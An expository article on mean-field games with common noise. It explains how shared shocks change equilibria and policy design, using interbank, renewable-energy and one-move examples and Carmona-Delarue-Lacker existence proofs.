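# Common Noise in Mean-Field Games: How Shared Shocks Change Equilibria and Policies

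## Games with very many players and the shocks they share

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of strategic behaviour in a very large population of similar players. Each player pursues its own goal and is affected by the others only in the aggregate. A driver, for example, cares how many cars are on the bridge but not who owns them. The idea comes from statistical physics, where a single average field replaces the individual interactions between a huge number of particles. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, brought it into game theory around 2006. Researchers have since used mean-field games to model subjects such as crowds, epidemics, electricity markets and trading.

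The classical theory assumes that each player's luck is independent of everyone else's. One household loses a job, another gets a raise, and over a million households these effects average out. Common noise, which economists call aggregate shocks, is randomness that hits every player at once, such as a recession, so its effects don't average out. Nobody can compute in advance the future of a population exposed to it. This changes what an equilibrium is and what a sensible player has to look at before acting.

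### The game with N players

Carmona, Delarue and Lacker (2014), in *Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, start from N players. Player i has a state Xⁱ, which might be a position, a bank balance or a stock of machinery, and the state moves according to

dXⁱ = b(t, Xⁱ, μᴺ, αⁱ) dt + σ(t, Xⁱ, μᴺ) dWⁱ + σ₀(t, Xⁱ, μᴺ) dB.

Here αⁱ is the action that player i takes at time t, and μᴺ is the population distribution, the share of the N players in each state. The function b gives the predictable part of the motion. Wⁱ and B are Brownian motions, the continuous-time version of a random walk. Each player has its own independent W (individual or "idiosyncratic" noise), while the same B appears in all N equations. The coefficients σ and σ₀ set the strength of the individual and common noise. Player i tries to maximise the expected total of a running reward f(t, Xⁱ, μᴺ, αⁱ) plus a final reward that depends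 on its own final state and the final population distribution. Some papers minimise a cost instead, which only flips the sign. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discrete-time version, which suits computers better, where a player's next state is a function of the current states and actions, a private shock and a common shock.

Wind and solar power make a good concrete case. In the model that Campi and Wu (2026), in *Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development*, propose, Xⁱ is the generating capacity of producer i and αⁱ is the rate at which it installs new capacity or scraps old. Capacity wears out at a rate δ. Wⁱ covers cloud, local turbulence and breakdowns at one site, and the common noise covers regional climate shocks and shifts in environmental policy. A producer with capacity x earns, per unit of time,

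x (P(t, x̄) − c_p) − c_I α − c_a α²,

where P is the electricity price, c_p the cost of producing a unit, and the last two terms the costs of installing and of adjusting quickly. The price falls as the average capacity x̄ of all producers rises, because renewable power costs almost nothing to run and sells first. This is the only channel through which the producers affect one another, and it is enough to make a game: how much it pays to build depends on how much everyone else builds.

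A best response is a plan that earns a player the most, given the other players' plans. In a Nash equilibrium every player uses a best response, so nobody gains by deviating alone. Such equilibria are usually too hard to find when N is large, because N interdependent optimisation problems must be solved at once. The mean-field game is the limit as N grows. Each player has a weight of 1/N in μᴺ, so in the limit a player can treat the distribution as given. Since the players are alike, we can study one typical player facing the distribution of the others. Under suitable conditions, players in a large finite game who adopt the limiting equilibrium policy are close to a Nash equilibrium of their own game.

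### Why individual luck cancels and shared luck stays

In the simplest case, players do nothing and start at zero, so Xⁱ = σWⁱ + σ₀B. The average state at time t is σ times the average of the Wⁱ, plus σ₀B. The first term has standard deviation σ√(t/N), which is 0.01 when σ = σ₀ = 1, t = 1 and N = 10,000. With the same values, the second term has standard deviation 1, regardless of the number of players.

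Without common noise, the law of large numbers makes the histogram of states approach a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ²t as N grows, so anyone could predict it before the game begins. The population is also predictable when players act. If everybody's policy and the starting distribution are public, the population follows one fixed path μ_t, which each player can compute in advance. Observing the population at time t then gives a player no information it couldn't work out from the time alone. This is why most of the literature can use policies that depend only on the time and the player's own state. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* that this can seem odd from a learning perspective, since such players cannot adjust if the population strays from the equilibrium path.

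With the common noise switched back on, the histogram is still a bell curve of the same width, but its centre is now σ₀B_t, which moves randomly over time. The limit is therefore a random path of distributions. At each time it equals the conditional law of a typical player's state, which is the distribution of X given the path of B up to then. The unconditional distribution of X is a wider bell curve, with variance (σ² + σ₀²)t, and no population in this example ever has that shape.

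The general result is called conditional propagation of chaos. With common noise, players become independent as their number grows only conditionally on the path of B, and their empirical distribution then converges to the conditional law they share, as *A note on Lévy-driven McKean-Vlasov SDEs under monotonicity* (2024) explains. Carmona and Zhu (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, reach the same conclusion using de Finetti's law of large numbers, which applies to players who are interchangeable without being independent. A common noise can also appear in the limit when the finite system has none. In the systems of *Conditional propagation of chaos for systems of particles with polynomial interactions* (2026), many small random inputs affect all particles equally and add up to a common noise.

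The shared shock can also act through players' rewards instead of directly on their states. *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (Moll and Ryzhik, 2025) uses an "aggregate state" Z, a random process that enters every player's reward, such as economy-wide productivity. When productivity drops, households' savings don't change immediately, but the return on saving or investing does. Households adjust their choices, and the distribution of savings shifts. The distribution is therefore also random here, even though the equation for each household's savings contains only individual noise.

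An event in a financial market can have both a common and an individual part. In *How much should we care about what others know* (2025), a price jump can affect all investors at once, while whether each investor is warned beforehand may depend on a private coin flip. In a large population, the coin flips average out so that a fixed fraction of investors is warned, but the jump remains random.

### Equilibrium along a random path

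Without common noise, finding an equilibrium means guessing a fixed path of distributions, working out a typical player's best plan against it, and checking that the plan, once everyone adopts it, regenerates the path. Carmona and colleagues keep this scheme and make the path random:

1. Fix a random path of distributions μ = (μ_t), where μ_t may depend on what has happened up to time t and on nothing later.
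2. Solve one player's control problem in that random environment: choose α to maximise the expected reward, with X driven by its own W and by the common B.
3. Compute the conditional law of the optimal X given B, and require that it equal μ at every time.

The first step fixes the random path μ by fixing a rule that assigns a distribution to every possible history of shocks, like a table with one row for each history. In the second step, the player knows the table but not which row applies. Strictly, these steps describe a strong equilibrium, in which B alone determines μ. In a weak equilibrium, μ may also have randomness that doesn't come from B.

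In the wind model the second step has an explicit answer. Campi and Wu show that the best installation rate is α = (Y − c_I)/(2c_a), where Y is the expected profit margin, added up from now to the horizon, on a unit of capacity that decays at rate δ:

Y_t = E[ ∫ₜᵀ e^(−δ(s−t)) (P(s, μ_s) − c_p) ds | information at time t ].

In this model μ_s is the average capacity, and common noise enters the formula through it. Without common noise, μ_s would be an ordinary function of time, Y could be calculated before the start, and the optimal plan would be a timetable. With common noise, Y is a forecast that changes with the shared shocks. If a run of regional shocks leaves total capacity low, expected prices rise and a producer should build faster than the timetable would require. The producer cannot infer this from its own capacity, which could be low because of bad luck at its own site.

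Even a player who knows the model and everybody's strategy cannot foresee the population's path, because it depends on shocks that have not happened yet. Laurière and colleagues give this as the reason why policies based on the player's own state alone are "in general suboptimal" under common noise. These games almost always assume what economists call "rational expectations", which Moll and Ryzhik explain as players holding the correct probabilities for everything, including the behaviour of others. Moll and Ryzhik think this is far too much to ask of real people, but even players who knew all these probabilities could not be sure of the outcome.

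What a player can know at a given moment is clearest in discrete time. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, write the motion of the population as a recursion:

μ_{n+1} = Φ(μ_n, π_n, ε_{n+1}),

where π_n is the policy everyone uses at step n and ε_{n+1} is the next common shock. (Their own operator has one more slot, so that it can also follow a lone deviator.) Each shock, once drawn, moves the whole distribution in a definite way. A player who knows the starting distribution, the policy and the shocks so far can therefore compute the present distribution exactly, with no need to observe it. About the next one it knows only the possibilities and their odds.

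### Why a large player is not common noise

A big bank or a government also affects everyone at once, and its influence does not fade as the number of small players grows. Carmona and Zhu mention banks that are "too big to fail" surrounded by many small ones. Models of this kind have a major player and many minor players. To a minor player, the major player's random fluctuations look just like common noise. Kolokoltsov and Troeva (2018), in *On the mean field games with common noise and the McKean-Vlasov SPDEs*, describe common noise as "a kind of neutral major player".

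Common noise is neutral in the sense that the players' actions do not affect it. A storm, for example, does not change course because more turbines have gone up. A large bank, however, responds to what small banks do, and chooses its own moves knowing that they will respond to it. The three-step scheme above therefore breaks down for a major player. A minor player can take the path of distributions as fixed while it optimises, because its actions do not move that path. Every change in a major player's strategy shifts the whole population, so Carmona and Zhu let the major player control the random path instead of taking it as given. Delarue and Mou (2025), in *Major-minor mean field games*, give this dependence of the population on the major player's strategy as the reason such games are harder to solve than games with common noise.

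A modeller can sometimes choose whether to treat something, such as policy, as common noise or as the decision of a player. In the first half of Campi and Wu's paper, shifts in environmental policy are part of the common noise. In the second half, a planner considers supply and demand when setting subsidies. The planner is a player, in this case a leader whom the producers follow.

### What a policy may look at

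A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and much of the literature on common noise concerns which inputs that rule should use. A population-independent policy, which Lambrecht and Laurière call "vanilla", uses the time and the player's own current state. A population-dependent policy also uses the current population distribution. A noise-dependent policy uses the history of common shocks instead of the distribution, as in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020), where the policy and the distribution are both functions of the noise sequence.

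A noise-dependent policy can do anything a population-dependent policy can, because the shock history, the starting distribution and everyone's policy together determine the current distribution through the recursion above. The reverse holds when the shocks are independent from one step to the next. If the shocks persist, as productivity does, a player who observes the population also needs to know the current value of Z.

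A shock that takes just two values has over a billion possible histories after thirty steps, and Lambrecht and Laurière regard history-based policies as intractable once the horizon is long or the noise has many dimensions. A noise-dependent policy is also tied to the starting distribution for which someone computed it, whereas a population-dependent policy can work from more than one. Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, reserve the name "master policy" for one that is an equilibrium from every starting distribution. Their own algorithm for common noise uses both the distribution and the full shock history as inputs. A distribution is a large object to condition on, with one number for each possible state. Whether conditioning on it is worthwhile depends on how much a player loses by ignoring the population,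 which varies a good deal from model to model.

To compare policies one needs a yardstick, and the usual one is exploitability. Write V(π′, π) for the expected reward of a single player who uses π′ while everyone else uses π. The exploitability of π is

max over π′ of V(π′, π) − V(π, π),

the most that one player can gain by breaking ranks. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. The deviator is too small to move the population, so the distribution follows the same random path in both terms, and the expectation averages over the common shocks.

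A version of the prisoner's dilemma in the survey by Laurière and colleagues illustrates exploitability. A cooperator earns three times the share of cooperators, minus the share of defectors, and a defector earns four times the share of cooperators. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 3 and a lone defector would get 4, so the exploitability of cooperating is 1. If everyone defects, each player gets 0 and a lone cooperator would get −1, so the exploitability of defecting is 0. A policy with low exploitability is stable against selfish deviation, but it can still leave the players badly off.

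With common noise, it matters which deviations π′ are allowed. Suppose everyone uses a population-independent policy and the maximum is taken only over other population-independent policies. The computed gain from deviating can then be zero even though a player who observed the population would gain by deviating, so the policy would be mistaken for an equilibrium. Lambrecht and Laurière let the deviating player observe the population and require only that the player's policy not change too abruptly as the distribution changes.

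## Models solved by hand: the cost of ignoring the population

A few games have an exact formula for how much a player loses by ignoring the population. The smallest lasts one move.

### A game with one move

Every player starts at a position x = Z + d. The common shock Z is the same for everybody, while each player has its own d. All of these are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1. The player chooses a move a and pays

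a²/2 + (x + a − M)²/2,

where M is the average position of the population after everybody has moved. Moving is expensive, and so is ending up far from the crowd. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this cost equals

(x − M)²/4 + (a + (x − M)/2)².

The player's move affects only the second term, which is zero when a = −(x − M)/2. The best move therefore takes the player halfway to M, and any other move raises the cost by the square of its distance from the best move.

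Suppose first that all players know M. They can calculate it from Z, the population's average starting x, before anyone moves. Each player moves halfway to M. For a given Z, the average move is −(Z − M)/2, so M = Z − (Z − M)/2, which holds only if M = Z. A player's starting distance from M is then d, and its expected cost is E[d²]/4 = 0.25.

Now suppose one player sees only x, while the others still know M. The player's best strategy is to replace M with an estimate. Z and d contribute equally to x, so the best estimate of Z is x/2, and the player moves by −(x − x/2)/2 = −x/4. The error in the estimate is Z − x/2 = (Z − d)/2, which has variance 1/2. The error in the move is half as large, so the expected extra cost is a quarter of that variance, or 0.125. The player's total expected cost is 0.375, which is 50% more than that of the others.

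If nobody knows M, everyone behaves differently, which changes M. Suppose everyone plays a = −kx for some k. The crowd then ends up at M = (1 − k)Z, which a player who sees only x estimates as (1 − k)x/2. That player's best move is −(x − (1 − k)x/2)/2 = −(1 + k)x/4. In equilibrium everyone makes this move, so k = (1 + k)/4, which gives k = 1/3. The crowd ends up at M = 2Z/3 and each player at 2x/3, a distance of 2d/3 from the crowd. Since x has variance 2, the expected cost is (1/2)(2/9) + (1/2)(4/9) = 1/3. Given x, M has variance (4/9)(1/2) = 2/9, so a single player who could see M would save a quarter of that, or 1/18.

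| What the others know | What this player knows | Its best move | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | −(x − M)/2 | 0.250 |
| M | only x | −x/4 | 0.375 |
| only x | only x | −x/3 | 0.333 |
| only x | M | −(x − M)/2 | 0.278 |

Playing −x/3 is an equilibrium among players who see only their own position x, because no other rule that uses x alone does better against it. But its exploitability is 1/18 if a deviating player can also see the population.

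Being uninformed also costs less when everybody is uninformed (1/18) than when only one player is (1/8). Players who can't tell whether a large x comes from Z or from d all hedge by moving partway towards zero. This pulls the crowd towards zero as well, so M varies less and players make smaller errors in estimating it.

If Z has variance s² and d has variance v, the lone uninformed player loses

(1/4) · s²v/(s² + v).

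With no common shock, s² = 0 and the loss vanishes, because every player knows that M is zero and needs only its own position. The loss also vanishes when v = 0, because all players are then in the same place and each can infer Z from its own position. A player therefore loses by ignoring the population only when it cannot tell how much of its position comes from the common shock and how much from its own luck.

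In every case the loss is a quarter of the variance of M that remains after the player has seen its own state. A similar calculation applies to much larger games. In *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Liu and Firoozi (2026) study a very general class of linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They split the cost of any plan into a part that the player's actions cannot change and the expected squared distance between the plan and the optimal rule, added up over time. The renewable-energy model of Campi and Wu has the same structure. In that model, the best building rate is (Y − c_I)/(2c_a), where Y is the expected future margin on a unit of capacity. A producer that departs from this rate loses c_a times the square of the departure. If it sees only its own capacity and has to guess Y, its loss per unit of time is at least the remaining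 variance of Y divided by 4c_a.

### Seeing the shock instead of the population

In both equilibria of the one-move game, M is a fixed multiple of the common shock Z. It equals Z when every player is informed and 2Z/3 when none is. A player who learns Z can work out M and does exactly as well as one who learns M directly, so the loss comes from not knowing the shock. Players can avoid this loss by using a population-dependent policy, which responds to the observed state of the population, or a noise-dependent policy, which responds to the history of shocks.

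The equivalence extends to games with many steps through the population recursion given earlier. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) treats a random starting distribution as part of the first shock, so the policy and the shocks alone determine the population's path.

To work from the shocks, a player must also know how everyone else is playing. Suppose a player learns Z in the population that plays −x/3, but wrongly believes that the others are informed too. The player expects M = Z when M is actually 2Z/3. The error, Z/3, has variance 1/9 and raises the player's cost by 1/36, half the amount by which knowing M would have reduced it.

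Friz, Gasteratos and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field games with rough common noise*, treat the equilibrium as a function of the shock. They fix one path of the common noise, which may be as jagged as a Brownian path, and give it to the players before the game starts. They then solve the resulting linear-quadratic game, deriving formulas for the players' actions and the path of the population. They also prove that the equilibrium depends continuously on the noise path, so a small error in the recorded shocks, measured with a distance designed for such jagged paths, causes only a small error in the equilibrium.

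Players in this version know the future shocks as well as the past ones, which no real player does. An ordinary noise-dependent policy can use only the shocks so far. Friz and colleagues justify assuming this foresight by its use in stress testing. A regulator might write down a full trajectory of imbalances on an electricity grid and ask how the operators of storage batteries would charge and discharge if they could plan for it. If the system still fails, the cause must be something like a lack of capacity rather than surprise.

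### Banks that lend to one another

Carmona, Fouque and Sun (2013), in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk*, give the best-known dynamic example. Bank i has log-reserves Xⁱ, the logarithm of its monetary reserves, which follow

dXⁱ = [a(X̄ − Xⁱ) + αⁱ] dt + σ(√(1 − ρ²) dWⁱ + ρ dB).

X̄ is the average over the N banks. Routine lending between banks pulls each of them towards this average at rate a. The bank chooses αⁱ, the rate at which it borrows from a central bank, and a negative αⁱ means that it lends. The number ρ sets how much of a bank's risk it shares with the others, from none at ρ = 0 to all of it at ρ = 1. Each bank minimises the expected value of

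∫₀ᵀ [α²/2 − qα(X̄ − X) + (ε/2)(X̄ − X)²] dt + (c/2)(X̄_T − X_T)².

The first term penalises large transactions. The second rewards a bank for borrowing when it is below the average and for lending when it is above. A regulator can set the strength q of this incentive through fees. The remaining terms penalise distance from the average during the game and at its end. The condition q² ≤ ε keeps the cost function convex, so a bank has a single best plan.

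To solve the game for very many banks, guess that the average m moves only with the common shock, m_t = m₀ + ρσB_t, and look at one bank's gap y = m − X. Subtracting the two equations of motion gives

dy = −(a y + α) dt − σ√(1 − ρ²) dW.

The common noise has cancelled. The bank's cost also depends only on y and α, so what remains is an ordinary control problem without any common noise. Its minimal expected cost from time t onwards has the form η_t y²/2 + κ_t, where η and κ are ordinary functions of time. Minimising over α gives the rule

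α = (q + η_t)(m_t − X_t),

and η has to satisfy

dη/dt = 2(a + q)η + η² − (ε − q²), with η_T = c.

This is a Riccati equation, a differential equation that contains the square of the unknown function, and here it has a closed-form solution. The guess that the average moves only with the common shock is correct, because the gaps average to zero over the population, and so do borrowing and lending.

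With a = q = 1 and ε = 2, η settles at about 0.24 when the horizon is long. Banks then return to the average at the rate a + q + η ≈ 2.24 instead of 1. Some banks lend what others borrow, so Carmona, Fouque and Sun describe the central bank as a clearing house that adds liquidity.

The Riccati equation doesn't contain ρ, so banks follow the same rule with or without common noise. They need more information to apply it when there is common noise. With ρ = 0 and many banks, the average stays at its starting value, so a bank only needs to track its own reserves. With ρ ≠ 0, it also needs the current average, which in this model the central bank has to announce. A bank that observes the common shock could instead compute the average as m₀ + ρσB_t.

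The formulas also show how much a bank loses by going without either. Suppose that a = q = σ = T = 1, ε = 2 and ρ = 0.5, that all banks start at zero, and that c = √5 − 2 ≈ 0.236, which keeps η constant. A bank that follows the equilibrium rule has an expected cost of (1/2)(1 − ρ²)η ≈ 0.089. If a single bank instead acts as if the average were still zero, it uses α = −(q + η)X, and its borrowing rate is off by (q + η)m. Half the square of this error, added up over time, adds about 0.095 to the bank's expected cost, which more than doubles it. The bank can do better by reacting less strongly to its own reserves, since part of any shortfall is probably shared. Among rules α = −kX with a constant k, the best has k ≈ 0.7 and reduces the loss to about 0.06, which is still two-thirds of the equilibrium cost.

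### The chance that the whole system fails

Lending cancels in the average, so the average depends on the shocks alone. If all banks start at zero, it is a Brownian motion with variance σ²(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N) per unit of time. Carmona, Fouque and Sun speak of a systemic event when this average falls to a default level D < 0 before time T. After a Brownian motion first touches D, it is equally likely to finish above or below D. The chance of touching D is therefore twice the chance of finishing below it:

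2Φ( D / (σ√(T(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N))) ),

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. For σ = T = 1 and D = −0.7 the formula gives:

| Shared part of the risk | 10 banks | 100 banks | Limit of very many banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.027 | below 10⁻¹¹ | 0 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 0.058 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Without common noise, the probability of a systemic event falls exponentially to zero as the number of banks grows. With common noise, it falls only to 2Φ(D/(σ|ρ|√T)). This limit is positive whenever ρ ≠ 0, but it can be very small, as the row for ρ = 0.2 shows.

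The lending rate a does not appear in the formula. Lending protects a bank from its own bad luck by keeping it near the average, but it does not change the average. With ρ = 0 and no lending, a bank defaults with probability 0.48, and all ten default together with probability about 0.0007. When lending is very fast, the banks move almost together. Most of the time nearly all survive, but with probability about 0.027 nearly all fail. The central bank's facility does not change this, because it works like faster lending.

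The equilibrium cost of a bank that starts at the average is (1/2)σ²(1 − ρ²) times the integral of η, so this cost falls as ρ rises. If all risk is common, the banks never drift apart and their cost is zero, even though the probability of a systemic event is at its highest, 0.48. This is because the cost function only penalises distance from the average and has no term for default. A bank that has reached the default level carries on borrowing and lending as before. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much banks would pay to avoid a collapse.

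Carmona (2020), in *Applications of Mean Field Games in Financial Engineering and Economic Theory*, calls the interbank lending model "a very naive model" and sees its main merit as pedagogical. For example, borrowers never have to repay, and all banks are the same size. Later work added a delay after which loans fall due, but this meant losing the explicit solution.

### When the shock moves everyone in parallel

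The interbank model stays solvable because the common shock moves every bank by the same amount and only the distances between banks matter. In *Translation Invariant Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, Lacker and Webster (2014) show that the same approach works far beyond linear-quadratic games. They call a function translation invariant if it doesn't change when the player and the whole population shift by the same amount. Functions of the local density of players have this property, as do functions of the player's distance from the average. Their theorem requires translation invariance of the rewards, the individual noise and the part of the motion that the player controls. The common shock's effect may depend on time and on the population distribution, but it must be the same for every player.

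Under these conditions, a solution takes three steps. First solve the game without the common push, which gives a fixed path of distributions μ̄ and an optimal plan α*. Next compute a random displacement S from

dS = b₀(t, μ̄ shifted by S) dt + σ₀(t, μ̄ shifted by S) dB, with S₀ = 0,

where b₀ and σ₀ are the predictable and random parts of the push. Finally, slide the whole solution along by S. The shifted distributions are an equilibrium of the game with common noise, and the same plan α* remains optimal. The proof takes only a few lines: a plan earns exactly as much in the shifted game as in the original one, so a better plan in one would be a better plan in the other.

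Lacker and Webster point out that the optimal actions in such a game are independent of the common noise. A player can therefore ignore the population, but only if it knows its position relative to the crowd. The one-move game, for example, is translation invariant. In its informed equilibrium everybody moves by −d/2, whatever the value of Z, but a player who sees only x = Z + d loses 0.125 because it cannot work out its own d. In terms of the player's actual position X, the optimal rule is to act as it would have acted at X − S, which requires knowing S. Similarly, the interbank rule uses only the gap between a bank and the average, which the bank cannot find from its own reserves.

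In translation-invariant games, common noise only shifts the population's distribution by a random amount, leaving it with the shape it would have had without the noise. In the interbank model, a bank that knows the current average would gain nothing from knowing the entire future path of B, because the shock never enters the equation for the gap.

Some games that lack the property can be rewritten to have it. If a player's drift contains a term proportional to its own position, Lacker and Webster subtract the population's average from that term and add the average to the common push, which lets them handle models of flocking birds. An older, multiplicative version of the idea appears in a model of incomes by Guéant, Lasry and Lions, where the equilibrium distribution always has the same Pareto shape and the common noise only rescales it.

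This method cannot solve the renewable-energy model, because the electricity price depends on the absolute level of total capacity. Adding the same amount to every producer's capacity lowers the price for all of them and changes how much each wants to build.

### When ignoring the population costs nothing

Laurière and colleagues call policies based on the player's own state suboptimal only "in general", and there are exceptions. The loss comes from uncertainty about whatever feature of the population affects the best action. If that uncertainty is zero, or if no such feature exists, the loss is zero too. Solvable models contain several cases of this kind:

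- There is no common noise, and everyone can compute the population's path in advance.
- The player's own state reveals the shock. This happens in the one-move game when d has no variance, and more generally when players start alike, follow the same rule and have no individual noise.
- The game is translation invariant and the player's state already measures its position relative to the crowd, as if each bank observed its gap from the average instead of its reserves.
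- The shock averages out of the objective. Carmona describes a market in which traders push the share price up or down by trading, while the price also has a random component common to all. This component makes a trader's wealth fluctuate but adds nothing to it on average. Traders who minimise their expected costs therefore ignore it, and their inventories contain only individual noise. With risk-averse traders the common noise would return to the problem.
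- The population moves randomly, but over a range in which it makes no difference to the best action.

Campi and Wu give an example of the last case. In their solar power example, the electricity price cannot exceed a cap of 300 dollars per megawatt-hour, and it stays at the cap for as long as total capacity falls short of demand. They start one set of simulations with a capacity of 1,000 against a demand of 1,500. Common shocks shift the total capacity, but the shortage persists throughout the run and the price never moves. With production costs of 5.65 dollars and capacity that decays by 0.5% a year, the expected future margin on a unit of capacity at time t is

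Y_t = (300 − 5.65) ∫ₜᵀ e^(−0.005(s−t)) ds.

This formula has no random terms. A producer should build until Y falls to the installation cost of 37.35 dollars, which happens at t ≈ 0.87 if the horizon is one year. The producer can therefore set an optimal timetable before the start, even though the common noise is no weaker.

These exceptions can be fragile. The timetable stops being optimal if shocks lift capacity above demand during the game, and the traders are indifferent only if they are risk-neutral.

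### How far explicit solutions reach

The solar example also includes a case that a formula can't solve. When Campi and Wu start it with a capacity of 2,000, there is a surplus and the price responds to every change in total capacity. The best building rate is still (Y − c_I)/(2c_a), but Y is now an unknown function of time and average capacity. Campi and Wu prove that exactly one such function exists and approximate the solution with neural networks. Y must be zero at the horizon, because capacity has no value once the game is over, so they train the networks until it comes close. In a one-year run with a shortage, where the exact answer is available for comparison, the mean squared error is about 0.00002. In the matching run with a surplus it is about 0.8, a typical error of 0.9 dollars on a margin that starts near 80. The approximation is still good, but it is noticeably worse in the surplus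 case, where producers need to track the population.

Linear-quadratic games remain tractable for much richer states than a bank's reserves. In the games of Liu and Firoozi, the state of a player can be an entire function. This matters for models with delays. If loans fall due after a fixed time, a bank's reserves no longer describe its situation, and one also has to know what it has borrowed recently. The optimal rule is

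α = −K(Π(t)x − r(t)),

where K is a fixed linear map, Π solves a Riccati equation and r is a random correction that depends only on the common noise. (Liu and Firoozi write the map and the correction with other letters.) Π contains no randomness, so a player can compute the whole of it before the game. Only r has to be updated as the shared shocks arrive, and without common noise it would be a timetable as well. The interbank rule splits in the same way, with (q + η)m as the part to update.

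The solution here is less explicit than the one for the banks. The correction r is part of a pair of coupled random equations, one running forwards in time for the population average and one running backwards for r. Liu and Firoozi prove that the pair has exactly one solution over any finite horizon, but they do not give a closed formula for it, so finding actual values still requires numerical computation.

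All these models make the simplifying assumption that players affect one another only through an average. A population-dependent policy therefore needs only one additional input, or one additional function if the state is a function. In the interbank model, banks can also replace the history of shocks with one number, the current value of B, because it determines the average. Solvable models thus make both remedies look simpler than they are in general, when a policy may need the whole distribution or the full history of shocks.

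An average also hides differences that would matter in other games. Suppose everybody in one population is at zero, while a second population is split equally between −1 and +1. Both averages are zero, so under the interbank rule a bank with reserves x acts the same way in both cases. But a pedestrian at zero who wants to avoid crowds should leave in the first case and stay in the second. The pedestrian needs to know more than the average, and a model in which only the average matters cannot show the loss from ignoring the rest of the distribution.

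Small changes often make a solvable model impossible to solve by hand. Carmona, Fouque and Sun write that the search for exact equilibria becomes "hopeless" if the banks' dynamics or objectives include a nonlinear term in the average reserves. Many realistic features would introduce such a term, for example a lending rate that jumps when average reserves fall below a threshold.

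## Existence theorems from probability: equilibria as random distributions

A game too complicated for a formula may still have an equilibrium, but this needs proof, because some simple games have none. Suppose every player starts at position 1 and moves for one unit of time, subject to individual and common noise. Each player chooses its rate of movement α to minimize the expected sum of α²/2, accumulated over time, and half the squared distance between its final position and 2m, where m is the population's average final position. A player who expects the average to be m will, on average, finish halfway between its start and the target 2m, at (1 + 2m)/2 = m + 1/2. Whatever average the players expect, they overshoot it by one half, so no expectation is correct and the game has no equilibrium.

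Carmona and colleagues use a game of this type to show the limits of their existence theorem, which appears to have been the first general one for games with common noise. The theorem covers games whose motion and rewards depend continuously on the state, the population and the action, provided the cost of acting grows fast enough. If rewards can grow like the pth power of a player's state, the cost of a large action must grow like some higher power of the action. The game above fails this condition because both costs are squares.

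### Why the usual proof breaks

Existence proofs for games without common noise often rest on Schauder's fixed-point theorem. In the simplest case, a continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself must have a point where f(x) = x, because its graph has to meet the diagonal. The theorem extends this result to infinitely many dimensions, where a continuous map of a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. A set is compact if every sequence of points in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set.

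An equilibrium of a mean-field game is a fixed point of a map on paths of distributions. The map sends each path to the one that the players' best responses to it would generate. Without common noise, compactness is easy to arrange, because it is enough to exclude populations that spread out too far or move too abruptly.

With common noise, a point is a table with one path of distributions for every possible history of shocks. The space of such tables is too large for the same argument. For example, let U be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below B₁, the value of the common noise at time 1, so that U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let the nth table put the whole population at +1 after time 1 if the nth binary digit of U is 1, and at −1 if it is 0. The populations in these tables all stay near zero, but any two tables disagree on half of all histories, so no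 subsequence converges.

The same tables show a second problem. When n is large, the nth digit of U is almost independent of anything one could measure about B₁ with limited precision, so the joint distribution of B and the players' position converges to that of B and an independent coin toss. For every n, the conditional law of the position given B puts all its mass on a single point, +1 or −1, but in the limit it is split evenly between the two. A small change in the joint distribution can thus change the conditional law completely, and Carmona and colleagues write that conditioning "fails to be continuous in any useful sense". Schauder's theorem needs a continuous map, and the map here involves conditioning on B.

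### A table with finitely many rows

Carmona and colleagues avoid both problems by making the table finite. They divide time into 2ⁿ steps and sort the change in B over each step into one of n cells. The population may depend on B only through this coarse record, though the players' own states still respond to the true B. The number of possible records is n raised to the power 2ⁿ, which is 16 for n = 2, 6,561 for n = 3 and about 4.3 billion for n = 4. Computing with so many records would be infeasible, but the proof only requires the number to be finite.

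With finitely many rows, the space of tables consists of finitely many copies of a space that already has suitable compact subsets. Conditioning becomes continuous too. Every row S has a positive probability, so the conditional law in that row is an ordinary ratio,

P(X lies in a given set and B belongs to S) / P(B belongs to S),

and small changes in the joint distribution change it only slightly.

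A player may have several equally good plans, so the map from a table to the best responses can return a set of tables. Carmona and colleagues therefore use Kakutani's theorem, which extends the fixed-point argument to such maps. The theorem requires each set of best responses to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.

Relaxed controls make such mixtures possible. A relaxed control lets a player choose a probability distribution over actions at each moment, instead of a single action, and the player's state then drifts at the average rate. Relaxed controls also help with compactness. A player who can only move at rate +1 or −1 can get closer to standing still by switching direction faster, but can stand exactly still only with a relaxed control that gives each direction a weight of one half.

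Players can often do without these lotteries. If the drift is linear in the action and the reward is concave in it, a player can replace a lottery with its average action without changing how the state moves or lowering the reward. Carmona and colleagues prove that an equilibrium without lotteries exists under this condition and a slightly more general one.

### What goes missing in the limit

The next step is to refine the table. Each value of n gives an equilibrium of the approximate game, described by the joint distribution of B, W, the population, the actions and the state. These distributions lie in a compact set, so some subsequence converges. Carmona and colleagues then check that the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. If a player had a better plan in the limit, one could approximate it by a plan that depends continuously on what the player observes. For large n, that plan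 would also beat the equilibrium plan in the approximate game, which is impossible. This proves existence for bounded motion and a bounded set of actions, and a second approximation extends the result to the general case.

One property can get lost on the way. In every approximate game B determines μ, but in the limit it may not, just as the binary digits turned into an independent coin toss. Carmona and colleagues therefore weaken the equilibrium condition from

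μ = Law(X | B) to μ = Law(X | B, μ).

The first condition defines a strong equilibrium and the second a weak one, in which μ still describes how the players are spread out.

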